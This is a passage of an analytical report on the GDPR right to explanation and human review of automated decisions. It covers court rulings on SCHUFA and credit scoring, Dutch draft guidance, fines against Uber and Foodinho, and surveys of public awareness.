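### Who weighs the trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret of the controller or someone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out such a rule, because the balance between secrecy and access depends on the case and national law cannot fix it in advance. A controller that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It may allow the controller to withhold part of the information to protect secrecy, but not all of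 it.

This takes the decision away from the party that benefits from secrecy. An authority that has the formula could also use it to check the explanation the person received, as the Vienna court had proposed.

Metikoš expects delay instead. He doubts that overburdened authorities and courts have the staff to examine large numbers of requests, and suspects that only the most determined and patient people will get an answer. The procedure may also be largely unnecessary, because courts rarely accept the trade secret and privacy arguments that controllers often make, according to Metikoš, who published a review of the explanation case law with Jef Ausloos in 2025. Twitter, Uber and Ola all failed with such arguments. The Dutch bank Bunq succeeded by arguing instead that an explanation would help customers evade its fraud detection. His commentary gives examples but no count, so "rarely" is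 a specialist's judgement. The fear of delay is reasonable, although D&B had kept CK waiting for years before this procedure existed.

German credit scoring had been an exception to that pattern. LG Bayreuth (2025), an April judgment of a Bavarian regional court, still recorded that SCHUFA's algorithms and weightings counted as trade secrets under a 2014 Federal Court of Justice ruling. The public knew only general points, such as that defaults and frequent changes of address lower the score.

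### SCHUFA and the score of 85.96%

OQ's case against the Hesse authority returned to the court in Wiesbaden after the EU Court's SCHUFA ruling. *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, an article on the marketing and data law news site PPC Land, describes the background. In July 2018 OQ applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA had no record of missed payments, and OQ had met her mortgage obligations. To a layperson, 86% looks like a good score, and OQ could hardly dispute it without knowing why it counted as high risk.

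The Wiesbaden court held that SCHUFA's general information was not enough. SCHUFA must tell OQ which of her data it used, why those data help predict repayment, and whether her neighbourhood played a part. It must rank the factors by influence, starting with the strongest, and explain how changes in the data would have altered the score and why a score of 85.96% meant high risk. It may withhold its formula, its exact coefficients and the composition of its comparison groups. PPC Land dates the judgment to 19 November 2025, but IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce summarising the court's press release, gives 19 December.

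This should be enough for OQ to spot a false entry or a factor she considers unfair. She still could not recalculate the score, so she would have to trust SCHUFA's ranking.

The court saw no plausible reason for SCHUFA to withhold an explanation of its old score when it was promising full transparency for the new one. SCHUFA had announced the new score in April 2025, with twelve criteria and published points that consumers can add up themselves. The older scores drew on more than 250 criteria, and Blasek (2025), in slides for a German conference, quotes a description of over 100 of them as partly hard to explain.

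The judgment also partly clarifies the EU Court's phrase "draws strongly". TeamBank argued that the score was one factor among several, alongside income and existing debts. The Wiesbaden court found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient even if other factors mattered too. TeamBank requested the score for every application and used a scorecard made specially for this loan because the standard one predicted defaults poorly.

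OQ first asked SCHUFA for details in August 2018. More than seven years later, she obtained a judgment that obliges the Hesse authority to act against SCHUFA, though the authority may choose how. Any explanation she receives would concern a loan she wanted in 2018, and the court has allowed an appeal.

### No explanation without a proven decision

Austrian courts at first ruled similarly. PPC Land reports that in August 2025 the Federal Administrative Court required the credit agency KSV1870 to explain the scoring procedure it had actually applied. But the Supreme Administrative Court reads Article 15(1)(h) more narrowly. In December 2025 it held that only a possible effect on a person is not enough to trigger the duty to explain, and it applied the same rule in June 2026 in Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026).

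In 2019, a mail-order company looked up a man's score with a credit agency. The company used such scores to decide whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments, and its software could automatically refuse these options to customers with bad scores. The man asked the agency for his data in April 2021. In January 2022, the data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its scoring logic, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order in November 2025.

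The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment because the lower court had found only that such scores were generally decisive in the company's dealings with customers. It had not established that anyone had made a particular automated decision about this man, or what effect the decision had on him. Without those findings, the higher court could not determine whether the score had strongly guided a decision or whether that decision had significantly affected him.

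This reading of Article 15(1)(h) is defensible, since the paragraph refers to automated decisions under Article 22. In practice, though, the man has to show that an automated decision took place before he can learn how it worked. The mail-order company is most likely to have the proof, so he would have to start by sending it an access request about a lookup from 2019. CK and OQ did not have this problem because each had received a refusal. The rule will be hardest on people who never receive a refusal, such as a customer whose checkout page leaves out payment by invoice. The man lost an order he had won, more than five years after his first request.

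### The Dutch draft guidance of April 2026

Courts assess explanations case by case, usually years later. The Dutch data protection authority has tried to set out in advance what a good explanation looks like, in draft guidelines. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the draft to 21 April 2026. The consultation closed on 26 May, and no final version appears to have followed, so the draft indicates how the authority may enforce the law but does not settle what the law requires.

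The authority distinguishes general from specific explanations. Organisations should give everyone a **general explanation**, usually before the decision, that covers the kinds of data they may use and the overall weight of each factor. They owe a **specific explanation** to anyone who asks about their own case. It should include the data that affected the decision, the weight of the factors in that decision, any intermediate steps such as a score or category, and the link between the data and the result. The authority recommends presenting this in layers, with a short overview first and further detail a click away. An organisation that leaves something out to protect a trade secret or prevent manipulation must tell the person so and say why.

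PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes how the authority grades models by how easily people can explain them. A formula that prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre is easy to explain, because anyone can see what one more square metre adds. Large decision trees and regressions with many variables are harder, and organisations may need extra techniques to explain them. One technique estimates how much each factor contributed to the result, and another, the *counterfactual explanation*, shows what different data would have led to a different outcome. According to a study the authority cites, none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it, so organisations may have to add context.

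In fully opaque models, many factors interact so irregularly that no available technique can recover how the inputs led to the output. The authority writes that no techniques yet appear to explain these models well enough. It does not ban them and leaves room for better methods, but an organisation must determine before deployment whether it can meet its duty to explain, and with a fully opaque model it currently could not. The authority also rejects asking a language model to explain itself as a way to meet this duty. A model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9 has justified the answer without describing how it produced it.

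A lender with an opaque model could replace it with a simpler one, much as SCHUFA is doing with its score, or keep it and have a clerk sign each refusal. Under the Amsterdam reading of Article 15(1)(h), the lender has no duty to explain the refusal if the clerk plays a real part in the decision. A strict rule on opaque models therefore gives lenders another reason to claim that their clerks play such a part.

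### Whether explanations help people contest

All these rulings and guidelines are based on the assumption that a person who understands a decision can challenge it. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts standard technical explanations to see whether such explanations would help people understand and challenge decisions. They contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six people. The experts had to imagine advising a bank whose model had refused two loan applicants, one correctly and one by mistake.

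Each expert saw three kinds of explanation for both applicants. Everyone saw a chart of the factors that matter most to the model overall. Each expert also saw two of three others: a chart of the factors in the individual case, a table of altered applications that the model would have approved, and a pair of if-then rules. The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and unsuitable for contesting a decision. The overall chart did worst. The table of altered applications did somewhat better. A small majority thought it would let a customer contest the refusal, but most did not think it would let her verify that the refusal was lawful and fair. The experts were evenly split on the individual chart. One said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", since they would at least know where to ask further.

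Only six experts rated the table of altered applications, so a small majority among them means little. The explanations were charts, tables and rules produced by software, with a short description attached, whereas the EU Court requires plain and intelligible language. Several experts asked for ordinary text, which might have improved the ratings. Nobody in the study contested a decision. The study is better evidence that a bank cannot simply forward the output of these tools than that explanations in general are useless.

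Freiesleben and colleagues make a more fundamental objection, which would apply even if the customer understood her explanation perfectly. An explanation of the model can show that it makes mistakes on cases like hers, but not that it made one on hers. Suppose Anna's lender rejects her application for a €10,000 loan and tells her that it would have approved €9,900. She reasonably replies that such similar applications deserve the same decision. If so, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the hypothetical approval rather than the rejection.

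The same problem arises if she learns that asking for *more* money would have raised her score. This is strange enough to suggest that the model's score is wrong for some similar application, but correcting that error might still leave her below the threshold of 0.90. Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of this result for three common types of explanation, even assuming the customer's intuition is right. Since nearly every model makes some errors, a lender has little reason to reverse a decision on such grounds.

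They would give Anna evidence about her own case instead. She should be able to run the model on corrected data and submit facts that it ignored. The lender should also tell her how often equally good models disagree about her. Suppose it trains 100 models in the same way on the same data, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general,

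P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse).

The bound assumes that Anna's data are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model to the others. A 30% chance of error is a strong reason for a person to look at her file again, though it does not entitle her to the loan.

Lenders could object that training many models is expensive, that letting customers query a model may expose proprietary information, and that responding to every new fact takes staff time. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that the right to contest may become meaningless without such evidence, and that a lender unable to support that right should perhaps not automate the decision. They think the GDPR already entitles people to much of this evidence, partly because Article 22(3) lets them state their point of view. That reading goes beyond what the EU Court has decided.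 In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court did not mention disagreement between models, and it left the controller to choose which changes in the data to report.

But explanations are more useful than this argument implies. Someone else's missed payment was counted against Anna, and she will not think to dispute it until she learns that it was. An explanation that identifies the payment and gives the score she would have had without it comes very close to the test on corrected data that Freiesleben and colleagues want. She then only has to prove that the payment is not hers.

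Discrimination is the other case in which an explanation can give a person most of what they need to contest a decision. The Dutch draft describes how a man in Finland asked why software had refused him a loan and learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. Using sex or language against him was objectionable even if both predicted repayment well, so he did not need to show that the model had misjudged his ability to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical grounds aside, but accept that people can contest decisions on them too.

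## Fines and orders by data protection authorities

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about people. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland's authority imposed on Meta in 2023, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed.

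### Uber's automatic deactivations

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. There were 171 drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the EDPB, the board that brings the EU's data protection authorities together. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024, for sending their data outside the EU.

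The third fine concerns deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers whose customer ratings were too low, and removed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority found that this violated the prohibition on solely automated decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about it. *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* (Newman, 2026) reports that the lack of information kept drivers from properly understanding and challenging the decisions.

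The CNIL describes the problem as a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority therefore had no reviewers to assess, and its decision does not indicate how much review would have been enough. The fine is relevant to Anna if software alone refuses her loan, but it gives no guidance if a clerk clicks to approve the refusal. It also does not cover permanent closures for fraud, which are not among the deactivations listed in the two official summaries. Uber did have reviewers for those closures, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had found no proof that their review was more than symbolic.

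The authority went further than the Amsterdam courts on one point. It treated temporary suspensions as significant because a suspended driver cannot earn anything through Uber, whereas in 2021 the district court had considered a temporary block too minor for Article 22.

Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that staff reviewed any permanent closure that followed, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, instead reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently by software alone. That would imply that it once did, but it may just be a loose paraphrase. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* noted in August that neither side had published the full decision,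 so outsiders could not check the evidence on this point.

Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The fine would be about €6.5 million per driver if no one else was affected. But that count covers only one of about five years and excludes everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, probably a much larger group. The authority has not published its own count, which makes Uber's argument harder to answer than it should be.

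The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, not on a sum per driver. The maximum for a company of Uber's size is 4% of worldwide annual turnover. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of turnover and 46% of the maximum. Uber has grown considerably since 2022, so the long investigation also raised the maximum fine.

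### Foodinho and Deliveroo in 2021

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has looked much more closely at reviewers and appeal channels. Its first case concerned Foodinho, which runs the Glovo food delivery app in Italy. The Garante fined the company €2.6 million in a decision of 10 June 2021, *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l*. Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* describes the decision as the first of its kind on the algorithmic management of gig workers.

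Foodinho's software scored riders and used the scores to distribute work. The Garante found that riders had none of the procedures Article 22(3) requires for obtaining human intervention, giving their side or contesting a result. It ordered Foodinho to create these safeguards and to check that its algorithms were accurate and did not discriminate. The company had 60 days to start and another 90 to finish reworking the algorithms.

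Six weeks later the Garante fined a competitor, Deliveroo, €2.5 million (Garante Privacy, *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l*, 2021). Deliveroo had not been open enough about the algorithms that assigned orders and let riders book shifts, according to A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery companies*. The Garante ordered the company to check periodically that the algorithms' results were correct. Such checks can catch small errors spread across many riders, but they do not give a rider who has lost a shift anyone to complain to.

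### The second Foodinho investigation

On 1 October 2022 a Foodinho rider, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. An employee disabled his account so that nobody else could use it, and the system then automatically sent him a message about the deactivation. Foodinho blamed human error and said it had no standard message for such a situation. Press reports of the message led the Garante to investigate the company again.

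Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out what the inspectors found on three visits between December 2022 and July 2023. Foodinho still gave riders an "excellence score" from 0 to 5, based on their last 28 days of work. In Florence, the number of orders delivered made up 45% of the score, customer ratings 33%, work in busy periods 17% and missed bookings 5%. Shifts became available on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and riders with higher scores could book first. Foodinho's own data showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day, so riders with low scores lost work, although the company maintained that riders were free to choose their shifts.

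Riders who disagreed with their customer ratings could send a "general" objection to a support team. They could see how many thumbs up and thumbs down they had received, but not which order or customer each one came from, so they could not explain, for example, that a delivery was late because the restaurant had been slow. Foodinho gave the Garante no information on how it handled these objections or how they ended. The objections also concerned only customer ratings, which were one of the four parts of the score.

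Foodinho argued that people supervised the score, and submitted an expert report that had found 198 manual changes across Italy in seven days. The Garante considered that far too few for a company with thousands of riders. More importantly, no human had taken part in calculating the scores. The manual changes either corrected scores afterwards or altered shifts, and altering a shift, for example by adding places, does not involve reconsidering a rider's score.

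The company could also stop riders from working altogether by blocking or deactivating their accounts. In 2022, when 36,545 riders made at least one delivery, it deactivated 6,369 accounts and blocked 53,861. It blocked accounts automatically under set conditions, such as when a rider held too much cash or had an expired document. An employee lifted the block once the rider had dealt with the problem. For a deactivation, the company first suspended the account and emailed the rider, who had six days to respond. If the rider did not respond, the company ended the relationship with a second email. If the rider did, the operations team was supposed to consider the reply.

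As written, this procedure is fair, with notice and a chance to respond before the final decision. Foodinho described a "manual check" of the data, but the Garante found no evidence that the check made any difference. It was hard to see what a reviewer could add on some grounds, such as booking two or more shifts on different days in under a second, which Foodinho took as proof that the rider was using a bot.

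### How the Garante tested the claim of human review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide without records of what Uber's reviewers did, but the Garante could compare Foodinho's database with the company's expert report.

The experts had reasoned that the caseload was low enough for people to have handled it. They counted 3,768 deactivations between 1 March and 20 December 2022, or about 13 a day. The inspectors' figure for the whole year averages about 17 a day, nearly 40% more, and does not include the 53,861 blocks. The experts had used averages for the checks on new riders' documents, but the detailed data contained peaks well above the rate they considered possible for a human.

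The most serious flaw was how they had selected the deactivations. Their database query kept only records in which the email address of the person responsible had the format of an operator's address, so it would have excluded any deactivation that the system had carried out by itself. A sample chosen this way will show human involvement in every case, whatever happened in practice.

The inspectors also found grounds for deactivation that Foodinho said it did not use in Italy, including bad ratings and too many reassigned orders. Operators had recorded reassignment as the reason for some deactivations. Staff at outside call centres had carried out many deactivations, and Foodinho could not show that it had given them instructions for this.

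This evidence does not prove that nobody read the riders' replies. A small team could manage seventeen deactivations a day, and the higher figure only weakens the experts' argument. As in Amsterdam, the company lost because it had not shown that its reviewers could and did influence the result. But the Garante based its finding on much better evidence than the court had. An individual rider could hardly prove such a case alone, since the flaw in the experts' sample was in one line of a database query.

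The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million. QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports that the company had to reword its messages about blocks and deactivations and have properly trained staff check the algorithm's decisions. It also had to prevent improper and discriminatory uses of customer feedback, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). A court in Palermo had already ruled in November 2023 that three of the four parts of the score were discriminatory.

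The Italian and Dutch authorities applied the prohibition on fully automated decisions differently. The Italian authority, the Garante, accepted that Foodinho could rely on the exception for contracts, but penalised it for offering no adequate way to challenge the results. The Dutch authority held that Uber had broken the prohibition, and its deputy chair said that a human should have looked at the decisions first. Under the Italian approach, a platform can keep its automatic blocks if it builds a proper appeal process, but under the Dutch approach that does not help a platform that had no right to automate the decision.

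### Whether the first order failed

More than three years after the first decision, the Garante found Foodinho in breach of the same paragraph over the same kind of score. It wrote that the breach was continuing, so the safeguards it had wanted in 2021 were still not in place. Foodinho objected to facing two proceedings over one matter and called the new investigation a "photocopy" of the first, which also suggests that little had changed.

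It is less clear that Foodinho defied a binding order. The company challenged the 2021 decision, and a court in Milan annulled it because the court found the fine excessive and thought it had no power to reduce it. The court calculated that the fine was 7.29% of annual worldwide turnover, according to Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Supreme Court judges have the authority to review and potentially revise*. That can be lawful, because the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million even where this exceeds 4% of turnover, but it is about four times Uber's percentage. The Garante took the case to Italy's highest court, which held that judges may change the amount of a fine and sent the case back, as Giustizia Insieme's *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* describes. In December 2023 Foodinho said that the case was still pending.

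Disobeying an authority's order is a separate breach of the GDPR. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl*, an entry in a public database of fines, does not list it among the breaches behind the 2024 fine. So the Garante did not punish Foodinho for ignoring the first order, perhaps because the order's legal force was in doubt. The first intervention seems to have failed to protect riders, probably in part because of the litigation.

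During the second investigation, Foodinho removed bad ratings and reassignments from its list of possible grounds, gave call-centre staff instructions on disconnecting riders, and deleted a second, unused rating that its representatives had been unable to explain to the inspectors. These were limited fixes to problems the Garante had pointed out, and Foodinho kept its method of scoring riders.

### Refused credit cards, energy contracts and solar panels

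Data protection authorities have penalised lenders mostly for not explaining why they refused credit. In May 2023 the Berlin authority announced a €300,000 fine against a bank whose software had rejected a customer's online application for a credit card. The customer had a good SCHUFA score and a regular high income, so he asked why. The bank described its scoring procedure in general terms but refused to say why it considered him a poor risk. The authority held that he could not meaningfully contest the decision without reasons specific to his case. The bank admitted the breach and changed its process. The fine came almost two years before the EU Court of Justice confirmed the right to such an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

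Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company in September 2025. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not give them adequate information when they asked why. The authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated.

In both cases the customers had evidence of good credit, which gave them unusually good reason to suspect a mistake. A customer with a mediocre credit record and a wrong entry would have had less reason to object. Neither authority announced that the customers had received their cards or that a human had reconsidered their applications.

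Two other cases challenged the use of automation itself. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. The case involved the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier, an arrangement much like the one in SCHUFA. Dealing with both companies together helps in practice because the supplier can provide the proof of a particular decision that Austria's Supreme Administrative Court now requires.

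The other case reached a Berlin court in August 2026. A solar company had run automated credit checks with SCHUFA before visiting potential customers' homes, and the court upheld the data protection authority's order against it. A household that never gets a site visit, like an online customer who is never offered payment by invoice, may not know there was a decision, so a right that they have to invoke is no help to them. An order that changes the process helps them without their having to act.

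### What the authorities punished

Sorted by the main fault, the cases look like this:

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| No human took part | Uber (2026); Foodinho's scores, order allocation and blocks (2024); KSV1870 and the energy supplier (2025); the solar company (2026) |
| A human took part, but the company could not show that this mattered | Some of Foodinho's deactivations (2024) |
| No adequate explanation | Deliveroo (2021); the Berlin bank (2023); the Hamburg financial company (2025); a second finding against Uber (2026) |
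| The person asked for a review and the company refused | None clearly |

Foodinho comes closest to the last group, since it had no procedure for challenges in 2021 and its channel for contesting ratings was nearly useless in 2024. But the Garante criticised the lack of safeguards in general and did not rule on the case of a particular rider whose request for a review had been refused. The German customers asked for reasons, and the authorities punished the poor answers they received.

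The lack of fines for refusing a human review is striking, because a refusal is the most direct way to violate the right to contest. But it does not mean that companies usually grant reviews. Such a fine requires someone to know about the right, ask for a human review, recognise the reply as a refusal and complain. The authority then has to choose that complaint from among thousands. By that point it will often have found a breach that is easier to prove, such as a missing explanation, which it can establish from the correspondence alone.

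Rubber-stamping is even harder to punish. If a lender's system refuses loans with no employee involved, an authority can probably tell from the logs, but the logs don't record whether an employee who confirmed a refusal gave it any thought. At Foodinho, the Garante needed three inspections and access to the company's databases to test the claim of human review, and even then it made the finding for only some of the deactivations. Because the fines reflect what authorities can prove, they are a poor measure of how common rubber-stamping is compared with having no human involved at all.

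### How often authorities enforce Article 22

There appears to be no official count of Article 22 cases. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists 3,059 fines of all kinds, of which Foodinho's €5 million fine is the 71st largest. The six fines on Uber, Foodinho (twice), Deliveroo, the Berlin bank and the Hamburg company make up about 0.2% of that total. There are certainly other Article 22 fines, but even ten times as many would be only about 2% of the total. The database leaves out orders without a fine, such as the one against the solar company.

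Fines are rare. The Dutch authority imposed a fine in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, according to EDPB statistics cited by PPC Land. Most complaints end in other ways, such as a warning, a letter that settles the matter or no action. Some of these outcomes may have given people the review they wanted, but such outcomes seldom become public.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lender receives 1,000 challenges a year and a proper review takes half an hour of staff time at €40 an hour. Reviewing them all costs €20,000 a year. If ignoring them carries a 1% chance per year of a €300,000 fine, the expected fine is €3,000 a year. A lender would also worry about its reputation and court cases, but a fine the size of Berlin's deters companies only if they think it fairly likely. Uber's fine changes the calculation for very large platforms, provided that it survives the appeal.

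### Delays, appeals and what reached the people affected

Authorities have not been much faster than the courts. The Dutch authority began investigating Uber in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, and reached its decision on automated deactivations five years and four months later, about four years after the conduct ended. The second Foodinho case took about two years from the first inspection to the decision. It involved fewer countries, whereas the Dutch authority had to coordinate its Uber decision with other European regulators.

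Newman estimates that Uber's appeal could take several more years, and the company is also still contesting the fines of €10 million and €290 million. An analysis cited by PPC Land found in May 2026 that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. Meta's €1.2 billion fine and Amazon's €746 million fine, which a Luxembourg court sent back to the regulator, together make up about 27% of the total. Because the 40% is a share of value and a few huge cases dominate it, it is not the chance that a typical fine will be challenged or annulled. Companies do, however, challenge the very largest fines almost routinely.

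A court can also annul an authority's decision for reasons unrelated to its findings on automated decisions. The Milan court annulled the Foodinho decision because of the size of the fine, not because of the findings on whether riders could contest their scores. The effect on riders was much the same as if the court had rejected those findings, because the dispute over the amount also left the order in doubt.

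Fines are useful evidence of how companies treated people, but much weaker evidence that the right to contest gave anyone a better result. The complaint by the 171 French drivers has led to fines of about €1.125 billion, but the drivers are not entitled to any of that money. The EDPB reports that Uber has stopped the violations, which should protect current drivers but does not reopen the old suspensions or repay the income drivers lost.

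Orders can help people more than fines, because they can require a company to create a missing review process. But the orders in the Italian cases applied to future decisions. As far as is known, neither the Italian nor the German authorities required a company to reconsider its past decisions, so a rider who lost an account in 2022 would benefit from Foodinho's trained reviewers only by applying again.

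PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action against Uber for compensation, Sterling reports. Fines have so far mattered more than damages in the Netherlands, possibly because courts have awarded only small sums, according to the law firm CMS's overview, *GDPR Enforcement in the Netherlands* (2026). Large class actions now before the Dutch courts could change that. The authority's findings should make it easier for drivers to prove a breach, but each driver would still have to show what a suspension cost them. Some suspensions date from 2018, so Uber may argue that claims over them are too old.

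## Surveys and test requests on who knows and uses the right

Most of the court cases and fines over automated decisions began with someone who knew enough to complain. The best evidence on how many people know enough comes from a Dutch survey, which the research firm Invior carried out for the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The regulator published the results on 21 April 2026, a year after the survey. PPC Land (2026) reports the figures.

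### What Dutch residents know about their rights

In April 2025 Invior sent an online questionnaire to 10,000 members of its citizens' panel, and 1,480 (15%) completed it. It weighted the answers by age and gender to match the adult population, and in May it held three online focus groups with 21 people in total. The stated margin of error, about 2.5 percentage points, covers only random sampling error. People who join a panel and complete a questionnaire about algorithms probably know more about the subject than people who don't, so awareness in the whole population is probably lower than in the survey.

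Among respondents, 89% knew that they can ask an organisation what it does with their data, and 81% knew that they can have the data corrected or deleted. But 37% did not know that they have a right to human intervention. Focus group participants thought this right important in principle but had not realised that they could invoke it.

Even the 63% is doubtful. Invior had put a made-up right on the list, "the right not to be treated by a computer", and 37% of respondents believed that it existed. Some people evidently accept any right that sounds plausible. Suppose that a share *k* of respondents really know of human intervention, and that everyone else claims to know of it as often as respondents accepted the made-up right. Then

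0.63 = *k* + 0.37 × (1 − *k*),

which gives *k* ≈ 0.41. The same correction lowers awareness of the right to ask about one's data only from 89% to about 83%, so the gap between the two rights grows from 26 points to 42. The correction may be too harsh, because the made-up right sounds rather like Article 22, and some respondents may have ticked it with the real one vaguely in mind.

People with better digital skills do not seem to know their rights much better. Wrong beliefs about rights in general were most common among people who rated their own skills as low, but 40% of the most skilled group thought they had no right to human oversight, a slightly higher share than in the whole sample.

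Invior also described six situations and asked how likely it was that an algorithm using personal data lay behind each. When a person looks at party supplies online and then sees advertisements for them, 87% thought it probable or very probable. Only 39% thought so for a job applicant rejected by several large companies, and 36% for someone who has waited years for social housing without being invited to a viewing. Respondents most readily suspected automation in targeted advertising, most of which does not affect people significantly enough to fall under Article 22, and were much less likely to suspect it in jobs and housing.

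Their doubts about the job applicant had some basis. The Dutch human rights institute reported in 2020 that just over one in ten employers used algorithms to select or assess applicants, so people may well have made those rejections. The housing situation, however, came from the real case of a man named Jason, who missed out on viewings because software had miscalculated his income. He found out only by requesting his data.

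### From an unexplained decision to a complaint

Asked whether an organisation had ever made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain it, 19% of respondents said yes. They mentioned rejected job applications, blocked accounts, fines, refused loans and wrongly stopped benefits. Converted into people, the answers look roughly like this:

| | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the questionnaire | | 1,480 |
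| Recalled an unexplained adverse decision | 19% of respondents | 281 |
| Complained to the organisation | 44% of the 281 | 124 |
| Went to the data protection authority | 5% of the 281 | 14 |
| Made no complaint | 39% of the 281 | 110 |
| Did not know they could complain | 31% of the 110 | 34 |
| Did not know where or how | 27% of the 110 | 30 |
| Did not think it serious enough | 20% of the 110 | 22 |
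| Saw no point | 18% of the 110 | 20 |

PPC Land calls these decisions automated, but the question, as reported there, did not mention automation. The count would include an applicant whom a manager turned down without giving a reason, but exclude someone refused by a fully automated system and given a clear explanation, so nobody knows how many of the 281 people could have relied on Article 22.

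The last four rows suggest what an information campaign could achieve. If the 64 people who did not know that they could complain, or did not know how, had all complained to the organisation, the number who did so would have risen from 124 (44%) to 188 (67%). A third of the group would still not have complained to the organisation. These percentages are based on only 110 people, so each could be off by up to about nine points.

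It is unclear what the 124 complaints achieved. Some may have led an employee to reopen the file, and others may have produced only a standard letter. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes an earlier survey in which Myers West questioned 519 social media users about content moderation. Of these, 230 (44%) had appealed, the same share as in the Netherlands. Many of them had found no instructions for appealing, or never got a response. Those appeals fell outside data protection law, but they illustrate that a complaint does not always lead to a review.

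Such a survey also cannot show whether a review would have helped the people who stayed silent. A respondent who remembers that nobody could explain a refusal does not know whether the refusal was wrong. Suppose that 30 of the 110 silent respondents had been refused in error and the other 80 had been refused correctly but without an explanation. All 110 would have filled in the questionnaire in the same way. Someone would have to reopen the files to tell them apart. Reversal rates come closer to measuring whether a review would help.

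### What 26 insurers told their customers

Test requests show how companies respond to people who already know what to ask for. For *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Dexe and colleagues had volunteers write to 26 home insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden between December 2018 and May 2021. Each volunteer was a real customer of the insurer and did not mention the research. The letter cited Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR and asked the insurer to explain, as a formula or in words, how it set the customer's premium.

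| Response | Insurers |
|---|---|
| No reply | 2 |
| A reply that named no pricing factor | 3 |
| Named factors but did not explain how they affected the price | 17 |
| Explained how at least one factor affected the price | 4 |

Of the 26 insurers, 24 (92%) replied, but only four gave the customer any of the logic requested in the letter, and none gave a complete account. The typical answer listed factors such as the customer's address, age and living area. An insurer in Denmark gave one of the better answers, explaining that a home in an area with few burglaries costs less to insure. Since the EU Court of Justice's 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, a bare list of factors would no longer be enough for a solely automated decision.

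Replies took between two hours and two and a half months, and it was hard to judge which were too late. In an earlier paper on only the seven Swedish requests, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke thought at least three replies probably broke the rule against undue delay, but the 2022 paper names only one of the seven.

Several insurers avoided the question by denying that they had made an automated decision. A Finnish company wrote that a price is "not a decision, but an offer", and a second Finnish company said that an insurance officer took part in the calculation and had the final say. A Polish insurer said its software only supported decisions. These statements may all be true, but a customer cannot check them. Insurance Europe (2025), the industry's European association, is more generous and says that customers unhappy with a premium calculated by software alone can ask a human to review it. This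 would not help a customer of the second Finnish company, which maintains that a human has already decided.

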